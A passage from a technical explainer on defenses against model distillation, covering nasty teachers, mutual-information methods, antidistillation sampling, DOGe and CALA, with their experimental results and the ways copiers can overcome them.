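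To use SCM, a copier must train accurate classifiers on correctly labeled images, and in most of these tests the classifiers had the same architecture as the teacher. A copier who can do that could instead train a normal teacher and distill from it, so some of the class relationships that SCM "recovered" may have come from the labeled images. HTC takes less computation and also helps without labels. When the copier had the CIFAR-100 training images but not their labels, HTC raised a ShuffleNetV2 student's accuracy from 64.4% to 74.2%.

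Jandial and colleagues also used the sequence to build a stronger defense. Later models in it tend to have more false peaks than the original nasty teacher, so a provider can release one of those instead. On CIFAR-100, this lowered a ShuffleNetV2 student's accuracy from 63.2% to 54.0%, while the ResNet-50 teacher's accuracy fell from 77.4% to 75.4% (a normal one scored 78.0%). The teacher's lower accuracy doesn't fully explain the extra damage, because nasty teachers stopped early in training, at about the same accuracy, did much less harm. The reported tests of this defense used ordinary distillation, so they don't measure how well it resists HTC or SCM.

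### A stricter test

Jandial and colleagues count a theft as successful if the student is more accurate with the teacher than without it. Yang and Ye (2024), in *Markov Knowledge Distillation*, use a stricter baseline, a student trained without a teacher but with label smoothing. Label smoothing takes a little probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all the classes, which often helps a student. They call a network distillable if any method produces a student that beats this baseline, and "KD-resistant" (KD is short for knowledge distillation) if one particular method fails to. By this standard, nasty teachers resisted the leading methods of the time, but a new one, Markov distillation, made them "fully distillable".

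Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, testing seven distillation methods on six pairs of nasty teachers and students with CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. HTC beat label smoothing in only one pair, which suggests that much of its earlier benefit came from smoothing the labels rather than from the teacher's knowledge. Markov distillation beat label smoothing in all six, by 0.05 to 1.5 points. They tested Stingy Teacher on the same datasets and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. There, the best method beat label smoothing in all eight teacher-student pairs, by 0.02 to 0.75 points.

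So the resistance did not last, but the copiers gained little by overcoming it. The damage also looks smaller in these tests. Ordinary distillation from a nasty teacher left students at most about one point below the label-smoothing baseline, whereas ShuffleNetV2 had lost between 7 and 33 points in the original experiments. Different teachers and training settings presumably explain much of that gap, so a provider can't count on the larger losses.

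### Why the information was still there

Nasty training changes a network's outputs more than what the network has learned. When Ma, Chen and colleagues plotted the features in the second-to-last layer, the network's internal description of an image, they found the classes about as well separated as in a normal network, but the logits had shifted heavily. They concluded that the method mainly alters the final layer, which converts features into logits. Two bird pictures with different features can therefore still produce different logits, and those differences carry information about the pictures even if the scores themselves are misleading.

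The loss also requires the probabilities to look wrong only at the temperature the provider chose, and a copier who has precise probabilities can apply a different one. Ye and colleagues found that every earlier defense they examined left considerable usable variation in the outputs at some temperature, and they trained a classifier to remove that variation.

### Minimizing conditional mutual information

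A soft label is useful because it distinguishes a handwritten 2 that looks slightly like a 3 from one that looks slightly like a 7. If the teacher returned the same list of probabilities for every 2, the student would learn from it only that the digit is a 2.

Conditional mutual information measures how far a network is from that state. Let $q_X$ be the probabilities for an image *X*, and let $s_Y$ be their average over all images with the same correct label *Y*. Then

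$$I(X;\hat Y \mid Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_X \,\|\, s_Y)\big]$$

where $\hat Y$ is the network's predicted label. The value is zero when all images of a class get identical outputs. Since a copier can change the temperature, Ye and colleagues minimize the worst case over a range of temperatures:

$$\min_\theta \Big\{ \mathbb{E}\big[H(Y, q_X)\big] + \lambda \max_{\alpha}\, I\big(X;\hat Y^{\alpha} \mid Y\big) \Big\}$$

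θ stands for the network's weights, and λ balances accuracy against protection. The power α is the inverse of the temperature, because raising every probability to the power α and rescaling them to add up to 1 has the same effect as dividing the logits by a temperature of 1/α. Each class has its own α because a copier could treat classes differently. The exact maximum is hard to compute, so the method samples many powers, uses a smooth approximation to the largest value, and alternates between updating the class averages and updating the network.

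None of the seven methods produced a student that beat label smoothing in any of eight teacher-student pairs. The teachers were also slightly more accurate than normal ones. For example, a ResNet-50 scored 78.7% on CIFAR-100 instead of 77.8%.

Ye and colleagues call a network undistillable if no student can beat label smoothing with any method that works from the teacher's probabilities. They haven't proved that their network meets this definition. The methods they tried all failed, but narrowly, with the best student in each pair falling short by between 0.03 and 0.3 points. The definition also assumes that the copier already has correct labels. A copier with unlabeled photographs could still use the teacher to label them and train a decent classifier, since the teacher's top class is usually right. The network's soft labels just add little to a student's training, whereas a nasty teacher's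 make the student worse.

### Fixed distortions, and the move to language models

These results support a general objection to fixed distortions. If a provider alters its outputs by a consistent rule that keeps different outputs different, the rule hides information without destroying any. A classifier that always swapped its scores for garbage trucks and carrots would badly mislead a student trained directly on its outputs, but a copier who worked out the swap could reverse it. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes such recovery as the usual response to altered probabilities, and lists among an adaptive copier's tools a step that estimates the clean labels before training begins. One such step averages the teacher's predictions over several slightly modified copies of an image, which suppresses distortions that vary from copy to copy. For distortions that stay the same, the copier can train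 a network to undo them, as Tang and colleagues did with MAD.

The objection has limits, because the copier usually has to know the defense well enough to reproduce it and can't fully reverse a rule that turns many different outputs into the same altered one. But customers also lose the information that such a rule removes, and anyone who relied on the probabilities to spot ambiguous images would notice.

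Most companies that sell access to language models return sampled text without the full probabilities, which the nasty teacher's defense depends on. In the BMW example, the false peak on the carrot is 26% at a temperature of 4 but 2% at a temperature of 1. A language model with the same scores, sampling at a temperature of 1, would write the wrong token about 2% of the time. The copier would have only the text, so it couldn't raise the temperature to enlarge the false peak, and the student would pick up very little of the distortion. If the provider made the wrong token more common, customers would also see it more often.

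HTC also needs the full probabilities, so it doesn't carry over to text either, but the objection to fixed distortions still applies. A copier who can reproduce a consistent way of altering text can generate pairs of normal and altered passages and train a model to convert the altered ones back. Few researchers have tested their defenses against such a copier. According to *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), work on language models still largely assumes that the copier trains on the outputs unchanged. Libon and colleagues describe antidistillation sampling as steering the choice of each token toward those from which a student learns little, rather than applying one fixed rule to finished outputs.

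## How does antidistillation sampling choose its tokens, and what did its first tests show?

Antidistillation sampling applies the idea behind gradient redirection to text. Mazeika and colleagues scored each class by how far a training step toward it would push a student's weights in a chosen direction, then moved probability to the highest-scoring classes. Savani and colleagues score each candidate for a language model's next token in a similar way, using the direction that makes the student worse at a particular task, such as solving math problems. Someone copying a language model usually receives only text, so the damage has to come from the tokens the teacher draws.

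The provider needs a task loss and a proxy student whose weights it can change. The task loss, $\ell(\theta)$, measures how badly a proxy with weights θ predicts a fixed collection of text from the task. Savani and colleagues use the negative log-likelihood, the quantity that fine-tuning reduces, but the provider could choose any loss that has a gradient.

### One training step on one candidate token

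Suppose the teacher has already written the text *c*, and *x* is one candidate for the next token. A student that trains on *x* changes its weights to make *x* more likely after *c*. For the proxy, one step of gradient descent gives the new weights

$$\theta_x^{+} = \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(x \mid c)$$

Here $q_\theta(x \mid c)$ is the probability that the proxy gives the token, and η is the size of the step. The step changes the task loss by

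$$\Delta(x \mid c) = \ell(\theta_x^{+}) - \ell(\theta)$$

If Δ is positive, training on the token makes the proxy worse at the task. Savani and colleagues call Δ a penalty because it penalizes text that is easy to distill. The name is a little confusing, since the defense makes tokens with a high penalty more likely.

Calculating Δ directly would take too much computation. The Qwen models in the experiments have a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, and for each token the provider would have to compute a gradient, update a separate copy of the proxy and evaluate the task loss. If the task loss covered 2,200 math problems, the provider would have to run the proxy more than 300 million times to choose one token.

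### Two forward passes instead of 150,000 gradients

The first saving comes from making the training step very small. The change in the loss, divided by the step size, then approaches an inner product of two gradients:

$$\lim_{\eta \to 0} \frac{\Delta(x \mid c)}{\eta} = \big\langle g,\ \nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(x \mid c) \big\rangle, \qquad g = \nabla \ell(\theta)$$

Dividing by η rescales every penalty by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which tokens score highest. The gradient *g* of the task loss doesn't depend on the candidate token or the text so far, so the provider can compute it once, before answering any queries, and store it.

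That still leaves a separate gradient to compute for each token in the vocabulary. Each gradient requires a backward pass, which works back through the network to find how each weight affected the result. A forward pass, which runs text through the network, takes less computation and produces the probabilities of all possible next tokens at once.

The second saving uses the symmetry of the inner product. One way to interpret the product is to move the weights in the direction that favors token *x* and watch how the task loss changes. But the product has the same value if the provider moves the weights along *g* and watches how the log probability of *x* changes. The direction *g* is the same for every token, so the provider has to make that move only once:

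$$\big\langle g,\ \nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(x \mid c) \big\rangle = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{\log q_{\theta+\epsilon g}(x \mid c) - \log q_{\theta-\epsilon g}(x \mid c)}{2\epsilon}$$

In practice, the provider saves two copies of the proxy, one slightly worse at the task, with weights θ + ε*g*, and one slightly better, with weights θ − ε*g*. At each position, one forward pass through each copy gives the penalty for every token in the vocabulary. A token gets a high penalty when the worse copy assigns it a higher probability than the better copy does.

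The paper gives two versions of this formula. The text uses the central difference above, while the box that sets out the algorithm uses a one-sided difference, which compares the worse copy with the original proxy:

$$\hat\Delta(x \mid c) = \frac{\log q_{\theta+\epsilon g}(x \mid c) - \log q_{\theta}(x \mid c)}{\epsilon}$$

The one-sided and central differences approach the same limit as ε shrinks, and both need two forward passes per token. The central difference is more accurate at a given ε because its error shrinks with ε² rather than ε. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, restates the method with the central difference.

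These models usually run with 16-bit numbers, so if ε is too small, rounding erases the change in the weights. If ε is too large, the function's curvature makes the estimate less accurate. Savani and colleagues chose ε = 0.01 after comparing the estimated penalties with directly computed ones on Qwen2.5-3B. Direct computation uses a Jacobian-vector product, which popular software for the attention layers of language models doesn't support. In their test on GSM8K, the approximation could even do better than the direct method.

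### The sampling rule, with an example

The teacher draws its next token from the adjusted distribution

$$\tilde p(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\log p(x \mid c) + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(x \mid c)\Big)$$

where $p(x \mid c)$ is the teacher's original probability, *T* is the temperature, and *Z* makes the results add up to 1. The weight λ sets the strength of the defense. At λ = 0 the teacher samples normally. The rule divides only the teacher's log probability by the temperature, so a given λ has more influence at a high temperature than at a low one.

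Suppose there are three candidate tokens, the temperature is 1, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The proxy gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and its only weights are its three logits. Let the gradient of the task loss be *g* = (−3, 0, 3), so raising the first logit helps with the task and raising the third hurts. With ε = 0.01, the worse copy's first logit is 0.03 lower than the original proxy's and its third is 0.03 higher. The better copy has the opposite changes.

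| Token | Teacher | Worse copy | Better copy | Penalty | Adjusted, λ = 0.1 | Adjusted, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.490 | 0.510 | −2 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.337 | 0.330 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.173 | 0.160 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.51 |

The first penalty is log(0.490/0.510) / 0.02 ≈ −2. The gradient of the first token's log probability is (1/2, −1/3, −1/6), and its inner product with *g* is −1.5 − 0.5 = −2, the same value.

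To apply the penalties, the provider multiplies each of the teacher's probabilities by $e^{\lambda\hat\Delta}$. At λ = 0.1 this gives 0.6 × 0.82 = 0.49, 0.3 × 1.11 = 0.33 and 0.1 × 1.49 = 0.15. The products add up to 0.97, and dividing each by that sum gives the probabilities in the table.

The average penalty, weighted by how often the teacher draws each token, estimates what a student would learn at this position. For the unaltered teacher it is 0.6 × (−2) + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = −0.5, so training on the teacher's tokens lowers the task loss. At λ = 0.1 the average is −0.06, so the student learns almost nothing about the task, while the customer still gets the teacher's preferred token about half the time. At λ = 0.5 the average is +2.07, which would make the student worse, but the teacher writes the token that was originally least likely more than half the time.

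Because λ is in an exponent, its effect grows quickly. The unaltered teacher is six times as likely to choose the first token as the third. This ratio falls to about 3.3 at λ = 0.1 and to 0.3 at λ = 0.5.

The exponential form also has a theoretical justification. Allouah and colleagues considered a provider that wants to minimize the value of its outputs to a student while staying within a fixed KL divergence of the original teacher. They proved that the best choice is to multiply each output's original probability by a decreasing exponential of its value. If an output's value is how much one small training step on it would reduce the task loss, this gives the antidistillation rule at a temperature of 1. In the example, the KL divergence from the original teacher is 0.02 at λ = 0.1 and 0.66 at λ = 0.5.

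Their proof covers complete outputs, while the sampling rule works one token at a time. The log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the penalties along a trace also add up. But the rule doesn't account for later tokens. It can choose a token with a high penalty that leads to a very instructive next sentence, or miss a harmless-looking token that would have led to a damaging one. Sampling from the ideal distribution over whole traces would be intractable.

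The derivation also simplifies training to one tiny step on one token, starting from the proxy's original weights. A real student is a different model from the proxy, and it takes many larger steps on thousands of traces, with its gradients changing along the way. The derivation therefore suggests why the method might work, but its effectiveness has to be tested by experiment.

### The experiments

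The teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes long reasoning traces and that DeepSeek made by distilling one of its larger models. The proxy was Qwen2.5-3B, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B, which comes from a different developer. Savani and colleagues chose this combination because a provider wouldn't know what kind of student model a copier would train.

The researchers tested the method on GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, which is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. For each benchmark, they set aside 30% of the training questions to compute the task loss. The students trained on the teacher's traces with LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that adds a small number of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

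To measure accuracy, the researchers let a model write its trace, appended the words "Final Answer" and the start of an answer box, and allowed 32 more tokens. This gave the model a chance to answer even if its trace had gone wrong. The method makes the scoring consistent but doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning.

Making the teacher less accurate would also hurt students, so the experiments needed comparisons at equal teacher accuracy. Savani and colleagues compared antidistillation sampling with two other methods. One was ordinary sampling at higher temperatures, which adds random errors to the teacher's text. The other, permutation sampling, computed the antidistillation penalties but shuffled them among the tokens and randomly flipped their signs. This kept the changes the same size but made them unrelated to which tokens would harm a student.

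### Damage to the students

On MMLU, the teacher started at 72% accuracy, and a student trained on its ordinary traces reached 52%. Antidistillation sampling reduced the student's accuracy to as low as 40% when it lowered the teacher's accuracy by 4%, whereas raising the temperature enough to lower the teacher's accuracy by the same amount left the student at about 52%. Random guessing on four-choice questions scores 25%, so the student lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing with antidistillation sampling.

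Removing all of the student's benefit lowers the teacher's accuracy much more. On GSM8K, the teacher could keep 70% accuracy while the student dropped below its undistilled baseline. With temperature sampling, the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% to do the same, so the penalties do something that ordinary noise doesn't. But 70% is low for this model. Allouah and colleagues measured 87% for the same teacher without a defense, so a provider using this setting would give more than twice as many wrong answers.

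When Zico Kolter presented the work of Savani and colleagues in April 2025, he said that it "kind of" works but was "not a practical approach yet". In the results he showed, a setting at which the teacher scored 80% on GSM8K lowered the student's score from 62% to about 45%. The teacher's traces at this setting were mostly reasonable, though the trace for a problem about children's pocket money might contain stray computer jargon.

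The size of the effect varies a lot between benchmarks. In slides for the NeurIPS conference, Savani and colleagues compared the three benchmarks at a teacher loss of 5%. The student lost roughly 10% on one, 20% on another and only 3% on the third, which they labeled a hard task for models of this size. The third is presumably MATH, where the student has little accuracy to lose. When Allouah and colleagues trained the same student on the teacher's unaltered MATH traces, it solved only 15% of the test problems.

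Permutation sampling harmed students much less than antidistillation sampling did at the same teacher accuracy. It is a stronger control than temperature because it changes the teacher's log probabilities by the same amounts as antidistillation sampling and differs only in which tokens it favors. The result supports the central claim that the proxy's gradients identify tokens that are bad for a student.

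Other researchers have reproduced the basic result. Allouah and colleagues used the same three models and repeated each test with three random seeds. On GSM8K, the defense lowered the teacher's score from 87% to 82% and a passive student's from 57% to 34%. The trade-off was better on MATH, where the teacher fell only from 61.8% to 61.2% and the student fell from 15.2% to 9.0%. Libon and colleagues report a similar ratio for GSM8K, with the student losing about 40% when the teacher loses 20%.

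The claim about the undistilled baseline is harder to extend to other tests. In the slides, training on ordinary traces improved a student by about 30%, while training on antidistilled traces made it about 6% worse. Yet Allouah and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B scored only 0.76% on GSM8K before any training. The model probably struggled with the required format as well as with arithmetic, and a student can learn the format even from bad traces. Compared with that 0.76%, the student that fell to 34% had still gained more than 30 points from the defended teacher. A provider that says its outputs teach a student nothing therefore has to specify how it tested the untrained model.

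### Why training looks normal to the copier

When a student trains on antidistilled traces, its loss on the traces falls, as in any successful run, but its loss on held-out text from the task rises. Savani and colleagues tracked both losses to check that the harm they had calculated for the proxy also occurred in real students.

The two losses can move in opposite directions because they depend on different inner products. When the student takes a small step on a token, its loss on that token changes by about

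$$-\eta\,\big\lVert \nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(x \mid c) \big\rVert^2$$

which is never positive. The task loss changes by about $\eta\,\langle g, \nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(x \mid c)\rangle$, which can have either sign. In the three-token example, a step on the third token with η = 0.01 lowers the loss on that token by about 0.011 and raises the task loss by 0.04. The student is learning exactly what the copier asked it to learn, namely to predict the teacher's text. The defense has made that text a bad guide to the task.

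A copier who watches only the training loss would see nothing wrong. But serious developers test their models on held-out problems, and a copier who does this after the first batch of traces could notice the poor results early, before spending much. In that case, the defense would do more to discourage the copier from buying more data than to trick them into training a bad model.

### How far the effect transfers

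The main experiment crosses model families, since the penalties come from a Qwen model and the student is a Llama. Savani and colleagues also tried Qwen models as both teacher and students, then Llama models in both roles, and got broadly similar results. They don't identify what the models have in common that lets penalties from one work on another. One plausible reason is that many of the same tokens are useful for a task in models trained on much the same public text.

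The size of the proxy matters less than how λ is calibrated for it. Savani and colleagues also showed that the defense worked on the Llama student with a smaller proxy, Qwen2.5-1.5B. When Allouah and colleagues made the same substitution but kept λ at 0.052, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 21%. After they lowered λ to 0.027, the teacher's accuracy recovered to 82% and a passive student scored 40%. With the larger proxy, the student had scored 34% at about the same teacher accuracy, so the smaller proxy gave somewhat weaker protection.

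The collapse occurred because the penalty is an inner product of gradients, whose size depends on the proxy and the task loss. The same λ can be mild with one proxy and ruinous with another. The range of usable values can also be narrow. *Antidistillation is Cheap* tested the method with Google's Gemma-3-12B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-1.5B as the proxy, and raising λ from 0.015 to 0.017 markedly worsened the teacher's text. A provider would have to retune λ whenever it changed the teacher, the proxy or the task.

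In that test, no setting gave strong protection without a large loss of usefulness. But the test wasn't an entirely fair one of transfer, because the sampling rule adds a penalty to each of the teacher's tokens and so works most naturally when the proxy has the same vocabulary. The original teacher and proxy were both Qwen models. Gemma and Qwen split text into different tokens, which could account for some of the weaker result.

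Xu and colleagues found more evidence of transfer by using the same derivation for a different purpose. They still steered an unknown student through a proxy, but replaced the task loss with the probability that the student picks a token from a secret list, which changes with the preceding text. A student trained on the teacher's outputs comes to slightly overuse the listed tokens, and the provider can later test for that bias. The researchers used Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and tested Qwen and Llama students on math, conversation and coding data. In the common fine-tuning tasks they tried, their method gave a better balance between text quality and detection than an earlier watermark. The result suggests that the derivation isn't limited to arithmetic problems, but it doesn't show that a provider can damage students on conversation or code, because a small bias in word choice is much easier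 to pass on than a loss of ability.

### The cost in computation

For every token, the provider runs the teacher once and each copy of the proxy once. The computation for each run is roughly proportional to the model's number of parameters, so the original set-up needs about 7 + 3 + 3 = 13 units of computation instead of 7, or about 1.9 times as much. The provider also has to keep both copies of the proxy in memory. As with ordinary sampling, each model can store its work on earlier tokens instead of reprocessing the whole text at every step.

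In practice, the delay has been longer than this estimate. The first two rows of the table come from Allouah and colleagues and the third from *Antidistillation is Cheap*. Each figure is a multiple of the undefended teacher's computation or generation time.

| Teacher | Proxy | Test | Estimate from model sizes | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 1.9 | 2.9 |
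| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 1.25 | 3.6 |

In the Gemma test, the defense slowed generation from 21.5 tokens per second to 14.6, a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining delay came from longer replies, which averaged 512 tokens instead of 247, partly because some got stuck in loops. These figures come from only 20 problems, so the ratio is uncertain. The same researchers needed almost 25 hours on one graphics processor to generate replies to the 7,473 GSM8K training problems. They couldn't use vLLM, a program for running language models quickly, because it doesn't support a second model that affects the choice of every token. A large provider could save some of this time by writing its own software, but it would still need the extra forward passes.

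The method adds little computation only if the proxy is much smaller than the teacher. With a 3-billion-parameter proxy and a 300-billion-parameter teacher, the same calculation would give an overhead of 2%. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of whether the damage survives later RL, used the default Qwen2.5-3B proxy with a teacher of only 1.5 billion parameters. By the same estimate, sampling in that setup takes five times the usual computation. For frontier models, it is still unclear whether such a small proxy would predict what harms a much larger student.

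### Larger models, other tasks and active copiers

The original experiments don't show whether the method would work on much larger models, because their teachers and students had only a few billion parameters. Later work has used similar setups. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) uses the same teacher, the same Llama student and the same three benchmarks. This makes its results easier to compare with the first ones, but leaves the method untested on anything like a commercial model. A stronger student might be harder to mislead, since it already knows much of what the traces would teach it, but it might also have more ability to lose.

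The tasks are narrow as well. All three benchmarks have short answers that a program can check, and in each test the provider protected the same task the copier wanted to learn. A company that serves the public would have to guess which abilities a copier is after and choose a task loss that covers them. It could combine text from many tasks, but their gradients might point in different directions, and then a token that harms a student's algebra might help its programming. The original experiments don't measure how protecting one task affects a student's other abilities.

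The tests also used little data. After the researchers set aside 30% of GSM8K's training problems, about 5,200 remained, far fewer than the millions of exchanges in Anthropic's accusation. More data gives the student more of the harmful tokens but also more correct working. The derivation covers only a single training step, so it doesn't establish which would have the larger effect over a long training run.

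The method acts only on text. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this leaves out students trained on the teacher's logits, a more widely discussed form of distillation. This gap matters less for commercial services that return no token probabilities, but it would matter to a provider that offers them, because someone copying the model could see how the teacher ranked the alternatives to each token it drew.

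Savani and colleagues argue that a copier can learn to reverse fixed distortions, but that their method avoids this weakness by using a hidden proxy to change every token's distribution during generation. They compare this to a stream cipher, a type of encryption that disguises each piece of a message differently. The comparison is generous, because the penalties are always the same for the same preceding text, and a copier could guess at the proxy, since the experiments used a public model. The provider is protected because the copier sees only one sampled token at each position, not the altered probabilities. But a copier might still benefit from the traces by identifying the bad ones, without recovering the original distribution.

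The original experiments don't test this, because every student trained on whatever the teacher wrote. In the April talk, Kolter said he expected that a copier could get around the method by filtering the traces or sampling again.

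## Can a language model's probabilities be altered more cheaply or more fluently?

Antidistillation sampling is slow because it runs two copies of a proxy student for every token. Four later methods avoid some or all of that work. Three of them train the alteration into the teacher's last step, which converts its internal representation of the text into logits, so no proxy runs when the teacher generates text. The fourth, Product-of-Experts, still runs a proxy, but only once per token. It moves the teacher's predictions toward the proxy's, whereas DOGe, one of the three trained methods, moves them away.

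### Retraining the output layer

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, adapted the idea of a nasty teacher to text. (The name is short for Defensive Output Generation.) They freeze the teacher except for its output layer, the matrix that produces the logits, and fine-tune that layer with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \sum_t m_t\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t \,\|\, q_t\big)$$

Here $p_t$ is the teacher's distribution over the next token at position *t*, and $q_t$ is the proxy's, both at a temperature of 2. The term $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is ordinary fine-tuning on correct text and keeps the teacher accurate. The mask $m_t$ is 1 inside the reasoning and 0 in the final answer, so only the reasoning comes under pressure to change. (The published formula has a plus sign before λ, but Li and colleagues describe making the divergence larger, which needs a minus.)

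The KL divergence here is the average of $\log(p_t/q_t)$ over the teacher's tokens. It grows fastest when the teacher gives probability to tokens that have almost none under the proxy, so a stray word in another language raises it far more than a plausible wrong number does. This probably explains why the balance is so sensitive to λ, which Li and colleagues set to 0.00003. At 0.00001 the defense gave only modest protection, and at 0.0001 the accuracy of both teacher and student fell to near zero. Each new setting requires another training run, but a run is short, at 100 steps of 128 examples.

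The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the defensive training used GSM8K problems. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and CommonsenseQA contains five-choice questions about everyday life.

| Benchmark | Teacher | Llama-3.2-1B student | Gemma-3-1B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +1.5 | −12.9 | −22.7 |
| MATH | +0.8 | −20.8 | −20.4 |
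| ARC-Challenge | −2.4 | −18.9 | −31.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.1 | −9.0 | −39.0 |

A defense that barely harms the teacher's performance and carries over from math to everyday questions would be a large advance on antidistillation sampling, but these figures are hard to interpret because Li and colleagues define their baseline, the "original" student, in two ways. In one place it is a student distilled from the undefended teacher, and in another it is a student before any distillation. Only the second definition would mean that the copier ended up worse off than with no teacher.

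Some of the falls are also suspiciously large. Li and colleagues describe Gemma's result on CommonsenseQA as about five times worse than the original, which implies a fall from about 49% to 10%. Guessing would score 20%, so the student was probably failing to give a usable answer. Llama-3.2-1B's reported loss on MATH is 20.8 points, so it would have had to start with a score of at least 20.8%. In the trace-rewriting study described earlier, Ma and colleagues got the same model to only 8.2% with full traces from an undefended teacher.

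Li and colleagues also state a theorem that students of the defended teacher will do worse. The theorem assumes that whatever is hard for the proxy to imitate is also hard for other students, and whether that is true is most of what a provider would want to know.

Outside tests of DOGe have been less favorable. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, who developed a rival method in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, reran DOGe with its official code. Some runs left the teacher with about 31% accuracy. In the usable runs, the teacher scored 83% to 87% on GSM8K and the student scored 55% to 57%, barely below the 57.5% for a student trained on ordinary samples. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a study of copying a model's ability to grade text, tested a defense of the same design. With Qwen3-1.7B, the defense lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points.

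### Removing information from the logits

Ye and colleagues protected image classifiers by minimizing conditional mutual information, which measures how much a network's output reveals about an image beyond its class. Fang, Zhang and colleagues apply the same measure to language models in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*. They minimize

$$I(X; Z \mid Y)$$

where *X* is the text so far, *Y* is the correct next token, and *Z* is the list of logits. Two different passages may both continue with "the", but the teacher's logits after each will differ, and those differences carry information that a student can use.

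The method multiplies the logits by a learned matrix, $Z' = MZ$. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a full matrix would have over 22 billion entries, more than the teacher has parameters, so Fang and colleagues use $M = E + AB$, where *E* is the identity matrix and *A* and *B* are thin matrices with an inner dimension of 32. These add about 0.1% to the model's parameters. Because the output layer is also a matrix, a provider could multiply it by *M* in advance and serve the result as a new output layer, with no extra work per token. The defended teacher would then have the same form as one protected by DOGe, though with a different training objective.

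Fang and colleagues prove that $I(X;Z\mid Y) \ge I(X;Z'\mid Y)$ for any matrix *M*. The proof assumes only that the altered logits depend on the text through the original ones. But the two sides are equal whenever *M* has an inverse, because anyone who knows *M* can then recover *Z*. The earlier swap of garbage trucks and carrots satisfies the theorem without removing any information. An identity matrix plus a small correction almost always has an inverse, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that this defense removes any information.

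The training objective therefore has to do the work. Fang and colleagues show that the measure equals $I(X;Z) - I(Z;Y)$, so they try to weaken the link between the logits and the text while strengthening the link between the logits and the correct token. Ordinary cross-entropy takes care of the correct token. Estimating $I(X;Z)$ directly is infeasible for a language model, so they substitute the angle between two gradients:

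$$L_M = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \cos(g, g')$$

Here *g* is the gradient that a proxy student gets from the original logits, and *g′* is the one it gets from the transformed logits. Minimizing the cosine between them turns the student's training step away from the direction the original logits would give, as prediction poisoning did for image classifiers. During training the cosine fell from 1 to about −0.2, an angle of roughly 102 degrees. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof connecting this term to mutual information.

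They tested copiers who train on both the teacher's logits and correct text, weighted equally. The table shows student accuracy in percent under ordinary KL distillation. Qwen2.5-7B was the teacher for the Qwen students, and Llama-3.1-8B was the teacher for the Llama students. MATH-500 is a 500-problem subset of MATH.

| Benchmark | Student | Correct text only | With original logits | With transformed logits |
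|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-3B | 68.4 | 73.1 | 71.7 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8 | 62.9 | 58.5 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | 25.4 | 24.0 | 20.1 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.2-3B | 40.1 | 41.3 | 38.9 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4 | 50.8 | 44.0 |

The teacher's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 53.8% to 50.4%. Across four distillation methods, students the defense had not trained against lost an average of 4.5 points on GSM8K, about half the 8.8 points lost by the models that had served as proxies. Qwen2.5-3B still gained from the transformed logits on GSM8K under all four methods. Where the logits did harm, the copier could ignore them and train on the correct text, just as a copier facing a nasty teacher could train on the labels.

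Even a perfect version of this defense would leave text unprotected. Fang and colleagues note that if the conditional mutual information reached zero, a student would learn no more from the logits than from the correct tokens, and distillation would become ordinary fine-tuning on text. Most copiers of commercial models already train this way. The experiments don't include a student trained only on text sampled from the defended teacher.

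### A small add-on with a dial

Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters, or CALA, leave the teacher and its output layer frozen and add a correction to the logits:

$$z = \tilde z + \delta\, A(h)$$

Here $\tilde z$ denotes the original logits, *h* is the teacher's last internal representation of the text, and *A* is the adapter, a small trained network. The setting δ ranges from 0 to 1, and at 0 the customer gets the original teacher's outputs unchanged.

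Training needs an example of bad imitation for the adapter to aim at. Dao and colleagues get one from a proxy student with weights φ. They compute its loss *L* on the teacher's traces, then take one step in the direction that makes the loss larger:

$$\varphi^{+} = \varphi + \rho\, \frac{\nabla L(\varphi)}{\lVert \nabla L(\varphi) \rVert}$$

The step is "virtual" because Dao and colleagues discard the new weights after using them once. Before that, they train the adapter to bring the teacher's probabilities closer to the worsened proxy's, with more weight on positions where that proxy is unsure. CALA's proxy is worse at predicting the teacher, whereas the one in antidistillation sampling is worse at a chosen task. A provider using CALA therefore doesn't have to choose a task loss, although Dao and colleagues did train the adapter on 6,800 math problems.

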